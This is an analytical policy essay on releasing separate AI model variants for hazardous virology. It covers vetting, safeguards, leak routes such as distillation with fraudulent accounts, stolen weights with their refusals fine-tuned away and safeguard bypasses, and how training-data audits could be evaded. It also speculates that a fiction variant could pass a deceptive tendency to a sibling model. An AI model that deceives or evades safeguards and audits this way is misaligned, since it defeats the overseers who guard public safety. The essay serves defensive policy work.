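Few background checks could reach 99%, so the developer also has to monitor how people use the model after they get access. OpenAI watches for use that doesn't match a customer's approved purpose. If a company approved for cancer research starts asking how to grow a respiratory virus, staff can ask why and suspend access. The need for monitoring is another reason to keep the most hazardous variants on the developer's own computers. Monitoring also offers some protection against people who use somebody else's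 valid credentials, which a check during the application can't detect.

The same formula supports much lighter checks for less hazardous tools. If the potential harm were only a thousand times the benefit, the odds would be acceptable even without vetting, and demanding grant documents would only drive away honest users. A fiction variant may need only an age check.

The fourth premise holds in a limited form. Developers can distinguish an established vaccine company from an anonymous stranger, which makes casual misuse harder, but they can't reliably distinguish a well-intentioned scientist from a malicious one in the same job. Vetting is therefore enough to justify giving approved organisations a moderately hazardous variant, but it isn't a sufficient safeguard on its own for a variant that could help start a pandemic.

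### What separate training data would change

A data-based public variant would make classifier mistakes less dangerous, because a question about viral engineering that the classifiers missed would reach a model that could reveal much less than Fable can. It could also give ordinary users better answers. At present, a question that triggers Fable's safeguards goes to a model that is weaker at everything, including statistics and programming. A version of Fable trained without the hazardous virology would in principle keep those skills. A hospital researcher analysing infection rates could then use the leading model throughout, even if it could give little help with modifying a virus. The developer could also use a less cautious classifier, which would block fewer harmless questions.

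How much a developer could relax a filtered model's safeguards is uncertain, because the most capable models can reason about subjects they were not specifically trained on. Anthropic used unpublished data about a simple virus used in gene therapy to test whether its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Their training data presumably included a great deal of virology, so the result doesn't show what a filtered model could do, but it is a reason to test such a model carefully before turning off any of its safeguards.

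Training the variants on separate data would not improve the vetting of users. Anyone who can use the restricted variant can draw on its knowledge, so the developer needs the same checks and monitoring as it would for Mythos.

Mistaken decisions would also take longer to change under a scheme based entirely on training data. Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards within about two months by retraining a small classifier. If it had instead filtered too much biology out of the training data, it would have had to train the model further on the missing material and test it again. Fine distinctions would also be harder to make. Wybitul's three levels of pathogen knowledge require only different entries in a permissions database, whereas a scheme based entirely on training data would need a separate variant or module for each level.

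The two methods can be combined. A developer could leave a small amount of very hazardous material out of the public model and use credentials to control everything else, including what individual users of the restricted variant may ask. OpenAI already does half of this, since it trains GPT-Rosalind on extra data and vets the organisations that use it. To do the rest, it would have to start with a general model trained without the hazardous virology, and add that material only to a version for the few laboratories that need it.

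## How restricted knowledge leaks

The fifth premise, that restricted knowledge stays restricted, can fail even if a developer vets every laboratory that applies for a virology variant. The knowledge can leak through the variant's training data, its weights, its answers, or the accounts people use to reach it. Even without a leak, a capable public model may look up or infer what its developer left out, and a rival may release a model trained on the sensitive data as well.

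| Route | What gets out | Who could exploit it | Can the developer reverse it? | Variants it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Published papers, or a restricted dataset that someone copies | Anyone able to fine-tune a model | No | Data-based variants with open weights |
| Weights | The entire restricted model | States, criminal groups and insiders, then everyone if a copy goes online | No | Data-based and safeguard-based |
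| Outputs | Whatever the model will answer | Rival labs with many accounts, or an approved customer | It can close accounts but not recall answers | Mainly safeguard-based; data-based if the copier has restricted access |
| Users | Use of the restricted model | Contractors, colleagues of approved users, buyers of stolen accounts | Mostly, by cutting off access | Data-based and safeguard-based |
| Re-derivation | Knowledge pieced together from permitted or searchable text | Users of a sufficiently capable model | Partly, by monitoring a hosted model | Data-based |
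| Substitution | Nothing; a rival supplies the same ability | Anyone able to run an open-weight model | No | Data-based and safeguard-based |

### Papers that are already public

Nobody can take back published virology papers, and, as described earlier, an attacker can cheaply fine-tune a filtered open-weight model on them, though not a hosted one. Withholding unpublished measurements gives much better protection, but only until someone copies them. A leaked dataset can also do more damage over time than a leaked answer, because people can train each new generation of models on it, and later models may learn things from the measurements that today's models would miss.

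### Stolen weights

Someone who copies a restricted variant's weights can run it without vetting, monitoring or classifiers, and can fine-tune away its refusals. The usual yardstick for this risk comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. According to a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Its five security levels (SLs) describe the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

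- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: organised criminal groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

Labs don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is roughly right, a state weapons programme that made a virology variant its priority could probably steal it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes even the top level only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

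Separate training data helps protect against theft because it reduces the number of places that hold the dangerous weights. When a public model has the same weights as the restricted one, every data centre that serves the public holds a copy worth stealing. A developer with a separate virology variant trained on the sensitive data could serve a few dozen laboratories from a few machines and spend heavily on protecting those machines. The computers used for training would need the same protection, as would the master copy of a model with removable modules.

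Giving approved users the weights removes most of this advantage, since any one of them can leak the weights. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum.

### Training on another model's answers

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts. One of the labs, MiniMax, redirected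 nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

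Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejects this account. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), he calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, since labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is partly about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs, which can't be determined from the number of exchanges.

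The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, not virology. Distillation trains a copy on another model's answers. A safeguard-based public model still contains virology knowledge, so any virology answer that gets past its classifiers can add to the copy's knowledge, and Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A data-based public model has much less virology to pass on, so the copy's developers would need another source for it.

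To distil the restricted variant, a rival would need access to an approved account. With only a few dozen approved laboratories, millions of exchanges would stand out, but copying a narrow skill might take far fewer. Researchers have improved capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, as noted earlier, and a laboratory asking 100 questions a day would collect that many answers in ten days. Copying a whole field would probably take much longer. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, or 305,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

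The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would be a poor defence for a virology variant, because a vaccine laboratory might trigger the detector by mistake and base an experiment on an answer that the developer had deliberately made worse. Suspending the account while someone investigates would be safer.

### Traits that pass between sibling models

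A model's answers can also pass on traits that are invisible in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their main experiment, in which a teacher model prompted to love owls generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

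A simplified version of the theory shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number sequences then change by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how sensitive those outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

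Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on unrelated text therefore tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so nothing guarantees a positive overlap.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect doesn't require a shared base model but is much stronger with one. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows their results for small Pythia models.

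| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Branched variants belong in the top row because they are further-trained copies of one pretrained model. This is a drawback of branching, the cheapest familiar way to make a few variants. Training the variants separately would weaken the effect but might not remove it. When Tang and colleagues had students learn from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text, preferences also passed between different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase the transfer.

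Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using a LoRA adapter. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one test, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples. Tang and colleagues did get the effect without an adapter, but in a much smaller model.

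Subliminal learning is a bigger concern for the fiction variant than for the virology one. The experiments involve simple preferences, and they give no reason to think that a list of numbers could teach a model how to alter a virus. But if the fiction variant had picked up a tendency to deceive, and a developer trained its public model on harmless stories the variant wrote, the tendency might spread even if every dishonest character were removed from the stories. Nobody has shown this happening between a fiction variant and its sibling, but a developer can easily avoid the risk by not training public models on a restricted sibling's output.

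### Borrowed and stolen access

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model in 2026 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic announced the model and gave about 40 companies access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. A handful of people in a private online chat gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group also used information from an earlier breach at another company. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems.

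The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. AIChief reports that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic found out. It also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the US government suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. The White House had not confirmed this.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is

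1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking restricted knowledge, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the comparison shows why a developer should give as few people as possible access to each restricted subject. With separate capability profiles, thousands of security engineers could use a cybersecurity variant that lacks advanced virology knowledge, and only a few dozen biologists would have access to a variant that includes it.

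Stolen access is also for sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, resellers in China sell Claude access for as little as a tenth of the official price. They keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials, and they sell customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. A reseller with a stolen laboratory account could therefore help a rival distil the restricted variant. These resellers sell ordinary Claude access, but a virology account would presumably sell for more.

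Unauthorised access is the easiest of the four kinds of leak to stop. A developer that hosts its model can close the account but can't recover the answers the intruder has saved.

### Looking up or working out what is missing

A sufficiently capable model might acquire knowledge during use that was filtered out of its training data. It could search the web for virology papers, read those a user supplies, or reason from the general biology it already knows. If it could do this well enough, the developer would have paid to build a filtered model that behaved much like an unfiltered one.

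Roland and colleagues answer this objection in an online discussion of GRAM. They argue that a hosted model would have to take in a lot of virology before it could give dangerous instructions, giving the developer a chance to notice and step in. Forcing the model to work this way would also use more compute than letting it answer from memory.

The argument about monitoring is stronger than the one about computing. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading it. Having a model read the same papers in three separate sessions would therefore take roughly as much computing as training on them once. That might inconvenience an attacker but wouldn't stop one, whereas monitoring can, but only if the developer hosts the model.

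The reply is also incomplete because it covers only material in the prompt, while the question included models that learn continually. A public model that retained what it learned from one user's virology papers could carry that knowledge into later conversations, where a monitor would see only a short question. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter what the model retains as carefully as the original training data, or at least keep each user's material separate.

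Experiments give only indirect evidence about how much restricted knowledge a model could re-derive. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions using an abstract supplied in the prompt, but that is far easier than reconstructing a field. A more informative test would give a filtered model as large as the leading models search tools and several days to work, then compare its results with those of an unfiltered model under the same conditions.

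How easily a model can recover knowledge removed from its training data probably depends on the type of knowledge. A model can find a published fact by searching, and it may deduce one that follows from general principles. It is less likely to deduce which of several thousand mutations makes a particular virus spread faster, because that depends on biological details that scientists usually have to measure. Models are therefore less likely to re-derive unpublished data on dangerous viruses than textbook virology. Filtering protects less completely when a model can recover what was removed, but it still helps, because an attacker has to find the material, get the model to use it correctly and, with a hosted model, avoid detection.

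### Rivals' open-weight models

Restricting one company's model does little good if people can download an equally capable one. Researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it catch up with the United States in AI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Maiwald and colleagues warn that without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep widening access to the dual-use abilities of leading models a few months after their release. They don't give separate figures for virology and cybersecurity, where the delays could differ.

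Suppose a lab's newest model reaches a dangerous level of skill in January, and the lab removes that skill from the public variant. If an unfiltered open-weight model reaches the same level in July, the restriction has delayed public access to that skill by six months. The lab's own models may have improved by then, and withholding their newest abilities would delay access to those as well. But an attacker who needed only the January level could use the open-weight model instead of the lab's.

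The usefulness of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do with it. In cybersecurity, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. Mozilla, for example, used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In biology, a delay may give laboratories time to prepare tests and treatments for known threats, but they can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus that nobody has designed yet.

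A developer should therefore compare its restricted variant with what people can already get elsewhere, as well as with its own public model. Anthropic made this comparison in June, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently over a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. A restriction can also send customers to those other models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, argued that the suspension might give Chinese open-weight models a big boost.

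Withholding data could also slow some rivals. Anthropic told American lawmakers that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, would help Chinese companies reach the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, according to Lawfare. If rivals do rely heavily on distilling leading models, a public variant that knows little virology would leave them with less to copy. They could still train on the published papers, so the delay would last only until one of them did so with a capable enough model and released the weights.

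## Requiring tiers by law and checking compliance

A company that keeps virology out of its public model can't make its rivals do the same. The sixth premise of the argument for separate variants is that someone can require companies to follow the scheme and check that they do. Neither the EU nor the United States currently requires it. Their rules for the most capable models are mostly about what a model can do and who may use it, and much less about its training data.

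A regulator would have to enforce three rules. Scientists and developers must classify data correctly, developers must keep restricted data out of the public model's training run, and only eligible users may get the variant trained on that data. Breaches of the second rule are the hardest to find. A second expert can spot a mislabelled dataset by reading it, and the regulator may find ineligible users in account logs. But if a developer secretly trains the public model on restricted papers, the only traces are in its own records and in billions of weights that nobody can read.

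### A Pathogen Data Board

The most detailed proposal is for classifying data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to turn their Biosecurity Data Levels into binding rules.

Suppose a company plans to measure how thousands of mutations in a bird flu protein affect its binding to human cells. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would enter the virus family, the traits to be measured and the amount of data into a simple tool from the Board, and the tool would give a provisional level. An institutional or regional committee would then review that level by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. The company could appeal a decision to an independent body, much as people can appeal some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

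The design responds to faults that Bloomfield and colleagues see in earlier American oversight of research. Ethics committees, for example, regularly have to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of studies far outside their members' expertise, so the Board's rules should leave little to local opinion. NIH has often overseen research that it also funded, whereas the Board would not fund scientists or act as their adversary. The Board would also cover privately funded laboratories. Pannu says on The Cognitive Revolution that outsiders can see government-funded work fairly well but private work much less.

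Clear rules can be evaded or become outdated. A threshold based on the quantity of data is easy to check, but a laboratory could avoid it by splitting one dataset into several. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argue that prevention should target dangerous capabilities because static lists miss new threats. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the Board revise its rules regularly, which helps only if the revisions keep up with the science. Nobody has settled how broad the rules should be. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough, or whether they would have to cover other biological data too.

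There is also disagreement over who should formalise data controls. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to give the task to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. That office already exists, so it could probably start sooner than a new board, but it answers to the president, which makes it a poor fit for the neutral arbiter that she and her co-authors want. If Congress doesn't act, they would have NIH write a first version of the controls, as it did with early rules on human research subjects and genetic engineering. However, rules tied to NIH grants would again leave out laboratories that don't take its money.

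Even a fully working Board would enforce only part of a tiered scheme, because its rules would cover only new pathogen data. The rules could keep next year's measurements of bird flu mutations out of public models, but they would not require AI companies to leave already published virology papers out of their training data.

### Arbitrage, cost and free expression

A laboratory could evade national rules by running its experiment in a country without them and posting the results online. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect agreement to be difficult but possible, since no country gains from the spread of these capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for large-scale data sharing. American rules could matter even before other countries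 join because, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues, most of the highest-tier data comes from the United States. Pannu argues that a pandemic virus is an unattractive weapon for a state because the state would struggle to protect its own population, so China should want controls as much as the United States does.

This is a good reason for states to cooperate on safety, but American policy on biological data also has a competitive purpose. In the press release *Congress takes steps to make biological data a strategic national resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology complains that China exploits public data from around the world while closing off its own. The United States already restricts exports of some advanced laboratory instruments to limit the datasets that rival countries can produce, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the Commerce Department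 to consider export controls on some training data too. A country that loses access to American data for competitive reasons has less reason to copy American safety rules and more reason to build its own datasets.

Cost is an easier problem. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that usage fees could help pay to run the shared research platform they want Congress to fund. They also expect precise definitions to save scientists time they now spend arguing over which rules apply. Pannu guesses that the strictest controls would reach only a few dozen laboratories. If so, the platform would be the main expense, though many more laboratories would have to work out which level their data belonged to.

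The free expression objection is harder to answer, because the rules would stop some scientists from publishing their full results. Bloomfield and colleagues say governments should be wary of barriers to data for this reason. They propose restricting only a small class of data, setting deadlines for access decisions, and letting scientists appeal. They want these protections partly because researchers have suspected NIH committees of using access decisions to block disfavoured lines of study.

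An appeal helps a scientist whose data the committee has put at the wrong level, but not one who wants to publish data that really is hazardous. A secure platform could offer a partial compromise by releasing statistics and vetted summaries while keeping the full measurements inside. A scientist could then report that certain kinds of mutation help a virus evade antibodies without publishing the table that a model would learn from. The drawback is that other scientists would need approval to check the finding against the data.

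A rule against training on published papers would raise a different free-expression question, because the government would be barring a company from training its software on text that anyone can read. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to new data.

### What EU law asks about training data

The EU's AI Act covers training data in more detail than American federal law does. A company that offers a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators that describes where the data came from and how the company cleaned and filtered it.

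The public summary is too coarse to verify a model's data tier. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. A scientific journal's domain might appear on the list whether the developer kept every paper or filtered out the ones on engineering viruses. The technical documentation is more useful because it should describe any filtering, but a developer can complete both documents without filtering anything.

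The Act puts further duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, these duties include adversarial testing, risk evaluations and incident reporting. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its possible safety measures include filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users, but a developer may choose others, such as classifiers that screen a model's answers. So a developer can use tiered data and separate releases to help meet these duties, but the EU doesn't require either.

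The Commission gained stronger powers on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer claimed in its documentation to have removed a virology tier, the Commission could ask for evidence and penalise a misleading answer, but a developer that never made the claim would not have to prove anything about its data.

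Specialised variants could fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't regulate biological models as a separate class, and whether one counts as general-purpose depends on how broadly regulators read the definition. It also exempts some scientific research and systems used only for defence or national security. A virology variant made solely for a military laboratory might fall outside the Act even though it is the version most in need of control. The draft EU Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would partly fill this gap by having an advisory group monitor biological models throughout their lifecycle. The group could alert EU institutions if a model seemed to pose a "biological systemic risk".

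### What American law asks

In the United States, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. The government has instead intervened in model releases. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which returned on July 1. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government restricted the models because of who could use them and what they might do, and could have done so whatever data Anthropic had trained them on.

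State laws and bills in Congress add other duties. The table shows their status in early December 2026. The information on state laws comes from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, and the information on the last three bills comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Measure | Status | Training data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Enacted September 2025 | No duty to filter or tier | Large developers publish and implement a plan for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents |
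| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025 | No duty to filter or tier | Large developers publish a safety protocol, keep test results and guard against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Introduced June 2026 | Tiered access to data on a federal portal | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | None reported | Independent evaluations; power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
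| MONITOR Act | Bill | None reported | Independent evaluations; government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possible limits on "inputs" | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards |

The *Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) is the only one of these measures with explicit data tiers. The House text calls for "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls" for different types of biological data. Senators introduced their version on June 11, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that day. The bill would have the Energy Department build a portal where American researchers could find data for AI work. It would set conditions for getting data through the portal but would not restrict AI companies from training on data they found elsewhere.

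The SAFE AI Act could in principle also be used to limit training data. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which plainly include training data. But Hashim and colleagues present this power as a way to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and computing power is a more obvious target for that. If CAISI used it to ban virology papers from training data, the ban would probably be challenged in court. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect.

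California's law could make tiers binding sooner, but only for developers that commit to them voluntarily. It requires large developers to implement the safety plans they publish. If a company's plan said its public model would exclude a defined virology tier, breaking that promise could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company could avoid this risk by describing its filtering vaguely or not at all.

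As a modest first step, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend requiring developers of leading models to disclose the categories of biological data they train on. Regulators would learn which companies use functional data on dangerous viruses, and would not have to decide in advance what each company should exclude. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want CAISI to cover specialised biological models that use too little computing power to count as frontier models. This matters for tiered releases because a small model trained on the right measurements could be more hazardous than a much larger chatbot.

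### Checking what a model learned from

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who wanted to confirm that a public model was never trained on a virology tier could start by running an independent classifier over the training data and reading a sample of what it flagged.

This would catch careless filtering, as well as a developer that defined "virology" so narrowly that most of the hazardous papers stayed in. But the auditor's classifier would miss some documents too, and might miss the same ones as the developer's if both were trained on the same labelled examples. More seriously, the auditor would see only the files the developer handed over, so a dishonest developer could train on one set of files and show the auditor another.

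Researchers have looked for ways to tie a model to its data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a method a "proof of training data". A basic version works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records exactly which data came between one checkpoint and the next.
2. It gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Changing the file later would change the fingerprint, so the developer can't quietly rewrite the record.
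3. The auditor picks some stretches of training at random, repeats them from the recorded data, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same as in the next checkpoint.
4. The auditor checks that the last checkpoint matches the model the developer released.

The researchers also use the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such effect on the data supposedly used just before it was saved, the record is probably false. This test takes much less computation than repeating the training.

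Random checks are good at catching large lies and poor at catching small ones. Suppose a developer trains on 550 billion tokens, in 10,000 stretches of 55 million tokens each, and hides 305 million tokens of virology, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attack. The hidden text fits into six stretches. If an auditor repeats *m* of the 10,000 stretches, the chance of including at least one of the six is approximately

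1 − (1 − *m*/10,000)⁶.

Repeating 100 stretches gives a chance of only about 6%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to repeat about 3,900, or 39% of the whole training run, which no regulator could afford to do for a leading model. The cheaper test would let the auditor examine many more checkpoints. Repeating training on different hardware also never gives exactly the same result, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a little extra training within that tolerance.

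An auditor could test the finished model without relying on the developer's records. The auditor could ask it virology questions, then fine-tune it on a small set of virology papers and see how quickly it improves. Roland and colleagues found that unlearned models recover much faster than filtered ones, so a rapid recovery would suggest that the developer had suppressed the knowledge after training on it.

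The auditor needs an unfiltered model for comparison to judge what counts as rapid, but some models, such as Evo 2, have no unfiltered version. Few companies would train a second leading model just for an audit. They could instead train small matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, though the effects of filtering change with model size.

Even a good test of ability can't establish what a model learned from. A model might do well on virology because the developer broke the rule, because the filter missed some papers, or because the model inferred the answers from permitted biology. A failing score doesn't prove that the developer obeyed either, since a few restricted papers may have made no measurable difference. The test result matters more than its cause if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from the public, but if a law bans training on certain data, a court will want to know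 the cause.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding watermarks and decoy records in restricted datasets so that officials can trace leaks. For example, a data owner could generate 1,000 random decoy sequences, place one in the dataset and keep the other 999 secret. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset would have only a one in 1,000 chance of rating the planted sequence as the most likely of the 1,000. A top rating would not show who had leaked the data, and a rival might have framed the developer by planting the decoy in its training files. A negative result would prove little, because a model can learn from a dataset without memorizing one odd record. The method also can't help with published papers, which have been on the web for years without decoys.

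Removable modules can cost less than branching, but they are harder for an outside auditor to check. With branching, the developer finishes the public model before adding any restricted data to a copy. It can lodge a fingerprint of the public weights at that point, and the auditor has to examine only the training that came before. With removable modules, one training run includes all the data, so the auditor has to confirm that the developer deleted the right module and then test how much virology reached the general weights.

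For a hosted model, the auditor also needs to know that the model the public uses is the one that passed. That requires access to the developer's servers both during training and after release. Checking who uses the restricted variant is simpler. An inspector can compare account logs with the list of approved users, or apply with false credentials to see whether the developer notices.

### Who gains from tiering voluntarily

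Developers that want to release their weights openly have the clearest incentive to filter their training data. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out viral data so that they could share their models without spreading the ability to design viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues expect controls on new data to make such open releases even safer.

A company that hosts its model has weaker reasons to use tiers, but the events of June may have strengthened them. If the public Fable 5 had lacked the most sensitive knowledge, the bypass that apparently prompted the government's order would have exposed less. Anthropic would then have had a better case for keeping the model available, though it is unknown whether the government would have accepted it. Losing a leading product for nearly three weeks could easily cost more than training a branch.

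Most developers of biological models have not acted on such incentives. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by the research group Epoch AI of about 370 models, which found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards, such as filtered data or access controls. They argue that a company investing in biosecurity pays costs that its competitors avoid, which creates a race to the bottom. A company that filters its public model might lose biology customers to a rival with an unfiltered one, and attackers would use the rival's model as well.

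A small calculation shows how quickly this can discourage even a well-meaning lab. Suppose filtering costs a lab *c*, and the lab values the resulting safety at *b*, but the benefit appears only if all *n* leading labs filter. If the lab thinks that each of the others will filter with independent probability *q*, filtering is worthwhile only when

*b* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹ > *c*.

With six labs, the benefit has to be about 1.7 times the cost if *q* is 90%, and 32 times if *q* is 50%. The model understates the benefit of one lab filtering alone, since its filter can still delay some attackers. But the model shows why a lab that is willing to follow a common rule might refuse to go first, and why it would value checks on its rivals even if it needs no checking itself.

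A large enough penalty can make cheating more expensive than complying. With the 6% chance of detection from the audit example, a $1 million fine would cost a cheating developer $60,000 on average, far less than the $1 million to $10 million estimated earlier for adding a virology branch. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $36 million on average. A law with penalties on the EU's scale could therefore deter cheating even with fairly weak audits, whereas a law with penalties on California's scale would require much better audits or fines for many separate violations.

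Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would also reward companies that do more than the minimum, with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. They want federal contracts and grants to depend on meeting basic biosecurity requirements. Purchasing conditions could take effect sooner than a general law, but they would have little influence on a foreign company that gives away its model weights and sells nothing to the American government.

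Labs that favour safety rules in general may still resist strict ones. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and said it would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Those audits would be worth having even if Congress never required data tiers, because without them others must largely take a developer's word that it left something out of its training data.
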